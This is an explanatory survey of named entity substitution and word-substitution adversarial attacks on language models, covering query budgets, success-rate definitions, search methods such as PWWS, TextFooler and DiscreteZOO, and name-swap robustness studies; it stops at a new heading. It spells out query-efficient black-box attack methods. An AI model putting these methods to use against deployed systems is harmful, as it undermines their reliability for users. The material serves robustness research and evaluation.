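# Named entity substitution as an adversarial attack on language models, and its cost in queries

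## Named entities, swaps and query budgets

Named entity substitution tests or attacks a language model by changing a name in its input. A named entity is a word or phrase that names a particular thing of a known type, such as a person, place, company, drug or disease. An entity swap replaces one named entity with another of the same type and changes nothing else. If the model's answer changes when the correct answer does not, the model has relied on the name in a way it should not have. Researchers first used swaps to diagnose models, and by 2024 some had turned them into an attack that must succeed within a small number of calls to the model.

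An entity's type is the category it belongs to, and each field has its own list of types. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, took their types from the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of medical terms that puts drug names under "Chemicals & Drugs" and diseases under "Disorders". Software found the names in their exam questions and assigned the types without human proofreading, so a "same-type" swap is only as reliable as that tagging. Many entities are several words long, such as "acquired immunodeficiency syndrome". An attack has to replace the whole name, and the replacement may have a different number of words.

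Most of the models in this literature are pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict words from a very large body of general text. A fine-tuned model is a pretrained model trained further on a smaller set of examples, for a task such as sorting film reviews or a field such as medicine. Xian and colleagues attacked both general-purpose and medical models, mostly open ones of roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models have superseded all of them.

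### When a changed answer is a mistake

An adversarial example is an altered input that a model gets wrong although it got the original right and the correct answer has not changed. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes the unchanged answer in its definition. In an actual attack, it is an assumption that the answer stays the same, and how safe that assumption is depends on which name replaced which.

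Some swaps replace a name with another name for the same thing. For example, if an exam question asks for the antidote to an acetaminophen overdose, replacing "acetaminophen" with the brand name "Tylenol" leaves the correct answer, acetylcysteine, unchanged. A model that changes its answer has failed to treat the two names as one drug. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, used physicians' annotations to make such swaps and saw performance drop by 1 to 10%.

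Other swaps change which entity a sentence refers to without changing the correct answer to the task. For example, a program that labels names by type should mark "Lisbon" as a place in "Maria flew to Lisbon on Friday", and should do the same for "Tashkent" if it replaces "Lisbon". A program that misses "Tashkent" has probably relied on recognizing certain city names instead of using the surrounding words.

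Swaps are harder to judge when the answer may depend on the new entity. The usual case is a multiple-choice question, in which the correct option is the key and each wrong option is a distractor. Xian and colleagues swap a name inside a distractor and leave the key unchanged. If a model that answered correctly before the swap now answers wrongly, the new name is an adversarial entity.

One of their examples shows the difficulty. A woman has a severe headache and vomiting after a wine tasting. She takes phenelzine, an antidepressant that can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure when combined with some wines and foods. The question is what is most likely to be elevated, and the intended answer is "blood pressure". The attack replaced the distractor "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone", and the model's answer went from right to wrong. But the patient also has a significant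 vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer, but the new option is not plainly wrong, so a physician should review it before anyone counts the change as a failure of knowledge.

Besides matching the type, the method removes the key from the list of candidate names as a safeguard. This prevents exact copies of the right answer from appearing as distractors, but not near-copies. Xian and colleagues mention "diabetes" as a distractor that can defeat a model when the key is "diabetes II". A patient with type 2 diabetes does have diabetes, so a model that picks "diabetes" has chosen a vaguer description of the right answer.

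Attacks that replace words with synonyms have a validity problem of their own. *LBA* (2026) presents a text as a success even though "buttocks" replaces "notch". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimated from crowdworkers' ratings that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks it examined did not preserve meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore reports a "real" success rate next to the automatic one, counting only the altered sentences that human annotators accept as equivalent. Those estimates do not apply to distractor swaps, which are supposed to change the meaning of an option and must instead be checked to make sure the new option is still wrong.

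### What the attacker sees, and how to count success

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The setting is soft-label if the model returns probabilities for the possible answers, and hard-label if it returns only the answer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a hard-label attacker as seeing only the top prediction, with no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients or output probabilities. The entity attacks of 2024 work under black-box, hard-label conditions.

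Each call to the model is a query, and the query budget, B, is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one input. Commercial services charge for queries, and a long run of near-identical ones is easy to notice. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reported that the leading word-substitution attacks needed hundreds or thousands of queries to produce a single adversarial example. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still lists the number of queries as an obstacle to using such attacks on real systems.

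The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs whose correct answer becomes wrong within the budget:

ASR(B) = (inputs answered correctly at first and wrongly after an attack of at most B queries) ÷ (inputs answered correctly at first)

Papers calculate an attack's success rate differently. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, calculate it only over inputs that the model gets right before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that including the other inputs would mix up the model's ordinary accuracy with its robustness. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the total number of wrong answers after the attack by the total number of inputs in the dataset. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy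 before it and calls the difference the success rate.

The same attack can yield three different figures, depending on how success is calculated. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack overturns 120 of those answers. The formula above gives an ASR of 120 ÷ 400, or 30%. Subtracting the accuracy after the attack (28%) from the accuracy before it (40%) gives 12 points. Dividing all the wrong answers after the attack by the whole dataset gives 720 ÷ 1,000, or 72%, if the 600 questions the model already got wrong are included and stay wrong.

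In 2024, Xian and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.3% with 8 queries against Flan-T5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, on exam questions that mention drugs. They do not state the denominator, but it must be the questions the model answered correctly before the attack, because those were only 26.5% of the total and the attack could not have overturned more than that. The attack therefore changed the outcome of about 13 questions in every 100. Since 26.5% is barely better than guessing among four options, many of the overturned answers were probably lucky guesses.

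An ASR also means little unless the attack budget is reported with it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a text-retrieval model before and after training meant to harden it. Under a small attack budget, the training seemed to cut the success rate sharply. The improvement was much smaller when the attacker could search more widely and for up to 512 steps instead of 128, so the small-budget test had made the model look safer than it was.

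### A long list at one position

Most earlier work on word-level attacks replaced ordinary words with synonyms. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, treats them as a search in which the attacker generates altered texts, discards those that break certain rules, and queries the model to find one that works. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations, which Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count in *Searching for a Search Method*. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, every word can take T + 1 forms, including the original. There are then (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, excluding the unchanged one. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5^10 − 1, or 9,765,624, altered versions.

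In an entity swap, a name of the right type can go in only one or two places, but thousands of names could go there. Xian and colleagues drew on lists of over 2,300 drug names and over 9,800 disease names, and their attack makes one replacement per question. Trying every disease name in one position gives about 9,800 altered questions, roughly a thousandth of the number for the ten-word sentence. An attacker could in principle try them all, but a set of 1,000 questions would take 9.8 million calls. Swapping two names at once would raise the count for a single question to about 96 million.

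A synonym attack changes one word at a time, and in the soft-label setting the attacker can measure progress after each change. Yoo and colleagues score each altered text by how far the model's probability for the correct answer has fallen, then keep the best and change another word. An attacker who swaps a single name and sees only the final answer can't measure progress this way. A failed attempt mostly rules out only that name, so the attacker is left to decide which names to try first.

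Success rates from the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable either. Yoo and colleagues point out that looser rules about valid changes leave more candidates, which makes success more likely whatever the search method. A synonym attack usually has to keep the new word close in meaning to the old one, while a distractor swap only has to keep the entity type, so it may replace one drug with another that has an entirely different use.

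### Distance between names

An attacker can choose which names to try first by their distance from the key in a text embedding, which maps words or phrases to vectors (lists of numbers) so that related meanings tend to lie close together. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

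Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. A two-dimensional embedding might place ibuprofen at (3, 4), the similar painkiller naproxen at (4, 3), and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive agent for medical scans, at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine for ibuprofen and naproxen is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. The cosine for ibuprofen and the scanning agent is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0, so the distance is 1. Vectors that point in opposite directions are at distance 2, the maximum. Vector length doesn't affect the distance, so a name at (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from ibuprofen.

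These coordinates are invented, and real ones depend on the texts or medical records used to train the embedding. The same drug can have different neighbours in different embeddings, so how well an attack chooses replacements by distance depends on how accurate its embedding is.

### Two senses of coverage

"Coverage" has two meanings here, and more queries increase both. Search coverage is how much of the list of candidate entities, or of the embedding space they occupy, the attack can reach. It requires queries because the attacker can only find out whether a name changes the answer by testing it on the model. Eight different names out of 2,300 drugs are about a third of 1% of the list. For the disease list, each further 1% takes 98 queries, which the attacker has to repeat for every question. Reaching across the embedding space takes fewer queries, since a few widely scattered names can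 sample its distant parts while leaving nearly all of the list untried.

Input coverage is the share of inputs for which the attack finds at least one adversarial entity within the query budget B. Measured over the inputs that the model first answers correctly, it equals the ASR at that budget. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) plots success this way, as a proportion of examples against B. Raising coverage takes more queries because some inputs are less fragile than others. An attacker who picks names at random needs about ten calls on average if one name in ten overturns the answer, and about a hundred if only one in a hundred does. The attack therefore tends to succeed on the fragile inputs early, and later calls are used on the rest. Different search methods also succeed on different inputs, so Chen and colleagues run several in sequence under a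 shared budget to raise what they call the overall coverage of successful attacks.

Search coverage and input coverage can differ widely. Against Flan-T5-xl in 2024, eight queries per question covered a third of 1% of the drug list but overturned 48.3% of the correct answers. If a question has no adversarial entity, an attacker could try the entire list, achieving complete search coverage, without adding to input coverage.

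## 2018-2021: Word-substitution attacks and the cost of searching

From 2018, researchers built black-box attacks on text as searches over word substitutions. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly, but in text the attacker has to replace a word with another real word, then query the model to see how its answer changes. Most attacks of the period assumed the soft-label setting. They differ mainly in how they use the model's probabilities and how many queries they need to collect them.

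### A population of altered texts

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the better ones. They attacked a model that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and a textual entailment model, which judged whether one sentence in a pair from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither.

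The algorithm's basic move replaces one word:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding adjusted to place synonyms near each other.
2. It takes the 8 nearest neighbours and keeps the 4 that a separate language model rates as fitting the context best.
3. It queries the victim model with each of the 4 and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

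The attack applies this move to the original text 60 times, producing 60 altered texts. If the model mislabels the best one, the attack stops. Otherwise it draws pairs of parent texts, favouring those closest to success. It builds each child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then changes one more word. The best text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack fails if no text has succeeded after 20 generations.

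The population-based attack fooled the review model on 97% of the inputs it had first classified correctly and the entailment model on 70%. A greedy version, which applied the basic substitution step without a population, reached 52% on the reviews. In one successful case, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", made a few similar substitutions, and caused the model to classify a negative review as positive.

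Alzantot and colleagues measured the time per successful attack on a review (43.5 seconds) but did not count queries. Their settings imply a maximum of roughly 4,800 queries per input (4 × 60 × 20).

### Ranking the words first

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, replaced the population with a single ranked pass through the text. Their attack, known as PWWS, collects synonyms for every word from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and queries the model with each synonym in place. For word i it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and records the drop as ΔP_i. It also replaces each original word with a marker for an unknown word, and the drop that follows is the word's saliency, S_i. It then sorts the words by

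H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack makes the chosen replacements in this order until the label changes.

The saliency weights have a limited effect on the order. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so one weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another. A large enough difference in ΔP therefore outweighs any difference in saliency.

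PWWS tests every candidate for every word before it replaces anything. For a 20-word text in which ten words have four substitutes each, it makes 1 query for the original, 20 for the saliencies and 40 for the substitutes, then one more for each new combination of replacements. The reviews in Ren and colleagues' IMDB data averaged 326 words, so the saliencies alone took over 300 queries for an average review.

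On those reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.6% to 5.5%, an ASR of about 94%. It did much less damage to a similar network that sorted news stories into four topics, whose accuracy fell from 90.6% to 56.7%, an ASR of about 37%.

### The entity rule in PWWS

PWWS also contains an early entity swap. If a word is a named entity, the attack adds another name of the same type to the word's list of synonyms. It picks the most frequent such name in a labelled collection of texts, after excluding every name that occurs in texts of the correct class. For "Chelsea" in a sports story, for example, it would add the organization that appears most often in other kinds of news, among those that never appear in sports stories.

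The rule selects a name because it is associated with a wrong label, and the model may have learned that association from similar data. The rule adds only one query per name, but the attacker needs labelled texts like those the model was trained on. Ren and colleagues assume that such a swap changes the meaning only slightly. That is reasonable for a long match report, where the other words still show that the topic is sport. In a short headline, however, the name may be most of the evidence for the topic, so changing it could change the correct label.

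The rule's contribution is unclear because Ren and colleagues did not compare PWWS with and without it. They describe the rival attacks as drawing their candidates from WordNet, so some of the advantage they credit to the replacement order could have come from the extra names. Later comparisons also left out the rule, because TextAttack's version of PWWS imports only the WordNet synonym swap.

### TextFooler and the value of word order

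TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), saves queries by testing substitutes one word at a time and stopping once the label changes. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's prediction changes. Starting with the most important word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, then queries the model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that most lowers the model's confidence and moves to the next word. On the 20-word text above, testing four substitutes for each of three words would take 1 + 20 + 12 = 33 queries, about half as many as PWWS.

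One of the victims was BERT, a pretrained model from Google with 110 million parameters in the version they used. Jin and colleagues reported the average number of queries per input:

| Task | Average length (words) | BERT's accuracy before and after | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% → 4.0% | 60 |
| Movie reviews, one sentence each | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 166 |
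| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 4,403 |

Jin and colleagues also tested changing words in random order while holding the share of changed words fixed. BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the ranking. They concluded that the ranking is crucial, but the result depends on the limit on changed words. An attack that may change only one word in six has to choose words that affect the prediction. Without the limit, it can keep changing words in random order until the prediction flips.

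All three attacks need the model's probabilities. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that uses only the final label. It picks 30% of the positions at random and swaps in random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong without the substitution, and a genetic algorithm optimizes the result. The method depends on having many positions to change. With only one replaceable name, its first stage only draws candidates at random.

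### Comparing searches on the same candidates

Each new attack in these papers changed the rules for valid substitutes as well as the search, so a higher success rate did not necessarily mean a better search. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm although the two attacks filter their candidates differently. Yoo and colleagues therefore held the candidates and constraints fixed and varied only the search. They repeated the comparison with three sources of substitutes: neighbours in a synonym embedding, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older, smaller type of network.

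Their comparison included greedy search, which tries every substitute at every position, makes the best change and starts again. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts after each round. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries grows with W² × T for greedy search and with W × T for one ranked pass. The comparison also covered particle swarm optimization, which Zang, Qi and colleagues had applied to text in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. This method repeatedly combines each text in a population with the best version of itself so far and with the best text in the population.

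Beam search and particle swarm optimization had the highest success rates, at very different prices. On Yelp reviews with BERT and the embedding neighbours, the results with no limit on queries were:

| Search | Success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 33.2% | 187 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% | 5,546 |
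| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The source of substitutes affected the success rate more than the search method did. Importance ranking succeeded on 33.2% of these reviews when the substitutes were embedding neighbours and on 92.3% when they came from HowNet, a far larger difference than any between the search methods in the table.

Yoo and colleagues also measured success at different query budgets. On both sets of reviews, ranking methods did better at small budgets, while greedy and beam search did better at larger ones. At the very smallest budgets, random order beat ranking, because ranking uses one query per word before it changes anything. A budget of eight queries would run out before the attack had ranked half the words in a 20-word sentence. They recommended beam search for short texts and importance ranking for long ones or when time is limited.

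### DiscreteZOO, step by step

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, wanted to know whether an estimated gradient could guide the search better. Their attack, DiscreteZOO, adapts zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), which estimates a function's slope from its values alone. If f is the function, x a point and u a direction of length 1, then moving a distance μ along u gives the estimate

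slope along u ≈ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) ÷ μ

An attacker can change an image in any direction, because any small change to the pixels gives another image. In text, the attacker can query only the points that correspond to real words, so DiscreteZOO takes its directions from the current word's neighbours in an embedding that the attacker supplies. This embedding need not be the victim model's own, but the method assumes that the two are smoothly related.

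The attack first ranks the words by replacing each with an unknown-word marker. It then works on one position at a time. Let e₀ be the vector of the current word and f(e₀) a score that rises as the model moves towards a wrong label. The attack samples M neighbours with vectors e₁ to e_M and queries the model with each. For neighbour i, the distance is μ = ‖eᵢ − e₀‖ and the direction is (eᵢ − e₀) ÷ μ. Multiplying the slope by the direction and averaging over the neighbours gives the gradient estimate:

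g = (1/M) × Σ [f(eᵢ) − f(e₀)] × (eᵢ − e₀) ÷ ‖eᵢ − e₀‖²

The distance is squared because the formula divides by μ twice, once in the slope and once in the direction. The attack then takes a step of size λ to the point e₀ + λg. The update rule in Berger and colleagues' main text subtracts the gradient, as one would to reduce a loss, while the algorithm in their appendix adds it to raise the score. The new point almost never coincides with a word, so the attack moves to the nearest word by cosine similarity and queries the model again. It keeps the new word unless the score has fallen.

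A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows one update. The current word is at (2, 2). A neighbour at (3, 2) raises the score by 0.10. Its displacement is (1, 0), so it contributes (0.10, 0). Another neighbour at (2, 4) lowers the score by 0.20. Its displacement is (0, 2) and the squared distance is 4, so it contributes −0.20 × (0, 2) ÷ 4 = (0, −0.10). The average of the two contributions is (0.05, −0.05). With λ = 20, the update moves the point to (3, 1), and the attack might choose a real word at (4, 1).

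One complete update takes M + 2 queries: one for the current text, M for the neighbours and one for the new word. This makes 4 queries for M = 2 and 12 for M = 10, or 3 and 11 if the attacker already knows the score of the original text. Xian and colleagues, who later adapted the attack to entity names, also give 3 queries as its minimum. Ranking adds one query per word, so on a 20-word text the first full update ends after 24 queries with M = 2 and after 32 with M = 10. The attack can finish sooner because it stops as soon as a sampled neighbour changes the label.

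A small M saves queries but gives a poor estimate. With M = 2, the estimated gradient can only point within the plane spanned by two displacements, although the embedding has hundreds of dimensions. The estimate also depends on graded scores. If the attacker sees only the final answer and no neighbour changes it, all the score differences are zero and the step does not move the embedding.

### When searching is worth the queries

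Berger and colleagues ran DiscreteZOO in the same software as Yoo and colleagues, against BERT models trained on movie reviews and SNLI. They still took substitutes from the embedding neighbours but varied how strict the constraints were. They also added three simple attacks that pass once through the text in random order and try one substitute per word: the closest allowed neighbour, the farthest or a random one. A fourth attack samples at random until the label changes or it reaches a limit, and it may change the same word more than once.

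The table gives their success rates on movie reviews, with the average number of queries in parentheses. In the first two settings, the similarity limit applies to both the replaced word and the whole text.

| Attack | Similarity at least 0.9 | Similarity at least 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 8 texts | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100% (2,504) |
| Importance ranking | 17.8% (30) | 78.2% (67) | 99.6% (154) |
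| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% (33) | 60.5% (66) | 97.9% (119) |
| Repeated random | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Farthest | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Random | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |
| Closest | 11.1% (5) | 27.0% (9) | 55.5% (13) |

At the 0.9 similarity limit, which Yoo and colleagues had used, the average word in the embedding had only 0.72 neighbours similar enough to qualify, and words with at least one averaged 2.63. An attack could try all of them, so a more sophisticated search had little chance of doing better than a random one. Without constraints, the attacks that tried only one substitute per word succeeded on 55.5% to 78.3% of the reviews, and the other four attacks in the table succeeded on nearly all of them. Of those four, repeated random sampling needed about 16 queries, while beam search needed 2,504. Berger and colleagues concluded that the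 benchmark's models were too easy to fool and its constraints too strict for a meaningful comparison of search methods.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. In the middle column, which comes from their appendix, beam search is 26 points ahead of repeated random sampling, though it used about fifty times the queries. They also tested only one of the three sources of substitutes that Yoo and colleagues used. On the same movie reviews, with HowNet as the source, Yoo and colleagues found a success rate of 82.4% for particle swarm optimization and 48.8% for replacement in random order. Attacks that used fewer queries also changed more of the text. Without constraints, repeated random sampling replaced 37.5% of the words, compared with 8.9% for beam search.

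The evidence against DiscreteZOO's gradient is stronger. At the 0.7 limit, DiscreteZOO had a slightly lower success rate than repeated random sampling and used nearly four times as many queries. The comparison somewhat favours random sampling because it could return to words it had already changed. These victim models were all BERT-sized or smaller, so the results do not show how these searches would perform against models with billions of parameters.

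When an attacker can change only one name, there are no words to rank and no changes to combine, so greedy search, beam search and importance ranking all reduce to trying the candidates one by one. The simplest attacks give the best evidence on which candidates to try first. Without constraints, the farthest neighbours succeeded more often than random ones, and random ones more often than the closest. The same order held on SNLI, where the success rates were 81.0%, 70.0% and 58.0%. Distance here is measured from the replaced word, and "farthest" means the farthest of that word's 50 nearest neighbours. Some of the farthest neighbours' advantage may come from substitutions that changed what the text meant.

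## 2019-2022: Name swaps in classifiers, entity taggers and reading models

From 2019, other researchers swapped names to find out what models had learned about those names. Most were testing for bias or poor generalization, not designing attacks. They drew replacement names from a list, usually at random, and compared the model's outputs. They tested models from 2021 or earlier, so their percentages are not failure rates for current models.

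### Famous names in classifiers and language models

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) measured how much a person's name affects the scores of two classifiers. One scored online comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the other scored their sentiment from −1 to +1. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

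They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, each containing a pronoun such as "he" or "her", and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. For each comment, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the names. The gap averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. They concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive, but its scale is twice as wide, so the gaps were 10–12% of the scale for toxicity and 18–21% for sentiment.

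Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how often a name changes the label by computing the Jaccard distance between the set of comments labelled toxic with the pronoun and the set labelled toxic with a name. This distance is 1 minus the number of comments in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counts as toxic. They took this to mean that roughly 10–40% of toxic comments change label, which is probably too high, because the distance also counts comments that become toxic. Suppose 100 comments are toxic with the pronoun, 75 of them stay toxic with the name, and 25 others become toxic. The distance is 1 − 75 ÷ 125 = 0.40, although only 25% of the toxic comments lost the label.

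Some of these changes may be correct. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores. They chose controversial names because these were likely to show an effect, so the figures do not describe ordinary names.

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that language models link common first names to public figures. Given only the word "Donald", GPT2-XL, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 series, predicted "Trump" as the next word with a probability of 70.8%. The probability was 99.0% after a news-style opening and still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The links depended on the training texts. With the news-style opening, GPT2-XL, which was trained on web pages, gave the expected surname for 62% of the people prominent in US news, while an earlier GPT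 model trained on fiction did so for 7%.

They then tested whether these associations affect reading comprehension. They wrote 26 short templates about two people, filled in two names, and then swapped them. The swap also changes which name is correct, so a consistent model should choose the person in the same role both times. Models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, chose the person in the other role after the swap in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases. For RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, the rate was 9.8% overall but 34.6% when one of the names was "Hillary".

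A model that rarely changes its choice when names are swapped can still be inaccurate, because it may pick the same wrong role every time. XLNet-base changed its choice least often of the SQuAD models but scored only 54.5% on the templates, while XLNet-large changed its choice twice as often and scored 82.9%.

After RoBERTa-large was trained on Winogrande, a collection of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, swapping names changed only 2.5% of its choices. Shwartz and colleagues suggested that training on many names in generic roles had weakened the model's associations with particular names.

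### The worst of fifty names

A model's average performance across names can hide a few names on which it does much worse. Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore tried 50 random names of the same type for each input and kept the ones that gave the worst and best results. They fine-tuned BERT for three tasks: deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, correcting grammar, and finding all the expressions that refer to the same person or thing (coreference resolution).

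They scored the tasks with F-scores, which combine precision (how much of the model's output is right) with recall (how much of the right output it finds). The table also gives the average score over ten random replacements and the share of inputs whose prediction stayed the same for all 50 names.

| Task and names swapped | Inputs | Original | Random name | Worst of 50 | Best of 50 | Never changed |
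|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, companies | 218 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar, people | 328 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75.0% |
| Grammar, countries | 82 | 47.9 | not given | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference, people | 210 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

Substituting a random name hardly affected the average score on any of the three tasks, because some names helped about as much as others hurt. Choosing the worst of 50 names lowered the score by 5 to 16 points. Coreference looks far less stable than the other tasks, probably in part because each input is a whole document and a change anywhere in it counts.

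Many of the names that caused errors were well known. The company names came from the Fortune 500, and replacing "Facebook" with "Microsoft" made the model miss a paraphrase. In the grammar task, replacing "Greece" and "Bulgaria" with "Oman" and "Venezuela" made the model change a correct "relies" to "rely" later in the sentence.

According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, this kind of brittleness suggests that the model does not form a general idea of a named entity. The random-name averages suggest a narrower problem, because BERT usually handled a new name as well as the original and failed on particular combinations of name and sentence.

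Balasubramanian and colleagues could not explain which combinations fail. On the paraphrase task, a company's frequency in the training data did not predict how well the model handled its name. The model did better on "Goldman", which appeared in only four sentence pairs, than on "Microsoft", which appeared in more than 30. In grammar correction, the number of pieces into which BERT splits a name made no significant difference, although some individual pieces caused problems. For example, BERT splits "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and the model deleted the name, perhaps because it treated the first piece as a preposition.

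They also proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It runs the model again with a name the model handles well, such as "George Bush", in place of the original and combines the two predictions. This raised the worst-case coreference score from 60.9 to 68.3 but required a second call to the model.

### Entity taggers

Entity taggers, which label names by type, are easy to test with swaps because the correct label stays the same. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set, a standard collection of English news, with a single new name. They repeated this with 20 names for each of the 15 most populous countries and averaged the scores by country.

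BERT's F-score was 98.2 on the original names and rose to 99.1 with common American ones. It fell to 92.0 with Indonesian names and 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. Almost all the loss was in recall. With Vietnamese names, 98.0% of the words BERT marked as people's names were correct, but it found only 84.2% of the words it should have marked. An older tagger that relied on whole-word embeddings fell from 96.7 to 84.2.

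The context often showed what type of entity a name referred to. In "Bottom team Ha Long Bay", the word "team" shows that an organization follows, but the older tagger labelled "Ha Long Bay" a person. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such systems rely mostly on the name and make little use of its context. When they also replaced place and organization names with Vietnamese ones, the older tagger's score fell from 91.2 to 73.6 and BERT's from 94.4 to 88.2. They sorted the organizations by hand into banks, newspapers, sports teams and other categories, because a sentence about withdrawing money from the Bank of America would make no sense with the New York Times in its place.

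Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, turned the entity swap into an attack on taggers. For each entity that the model had tagged correctly, the attack worked as follows:

1. It drew 50 random candidates of the same type from the entities in the dataset.
2. It discarded any candidate that made the new sentence too different from the original, requiring a similarity of at least 0.8 according to a separate sentence-embedding model.
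3. It ran the tagger on the remaining sentences and checked for wrong labels.
4. From the candidates that succeeded, it kept the one whose sentence was most similar to the original.

The attack needs only the tagger's final labels, so it works in a black-box, hard-label setting, with at most 50 queries per entity. The attacker can calculate the sentence similarities without querying the tagger, so trying the most similar candidate first and stopping at the first success could give the same result with fewer queries.

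Dirkson and colleagues tested entity replacement against BERT on about 500 sentences from each of four datasets. The attack succeeded on 97.5% of the entities in CoNLL-2003 and 89.5% in W-NUT 2017, a collection of online discussions with unusual names. On two biomedical datasets, which cover diseases and chemicals, it succeeded on 99.2% and 99.4%. BERT versions with biomedical training did no better, as the attack still succeeded on more than 99% of entities. Replacing the words around an entity with synonyms instead made BERT mislabel the whole entity in only 20% to 42% of cases.

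The number of attempts explains much of the difference between these success rates and the scores in the high 80s and 90s that Agarwal and colleagues found for BERT. If a share p of the candidates fools the tagger, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^50, which is 97.5% when p is about 7%. The true average must have been somewhat higher, because some entities are easier to attack than others and the similarity filter removed some candidates. An attacker with 50 tries could still fool a tagger on almost every entity, even if the tagger labels roughly nine out of ten random replacements correctly.

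One swap replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan, and some fooled the tagger just by changing "New York" to "NEW YORK". Human judges found no significant loss of grammaticality from the entity swaps. On every dataset except CoNLL-2003, the names that fooled the tagger were significantly rarer in the training data than the ones they replaced, which differs from what Balasubramanian and colleagues found for paraphrases. Rarity may matter more in entity tagging because the tagger has to recognize the name itself.

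### Reading passages with renamed answers

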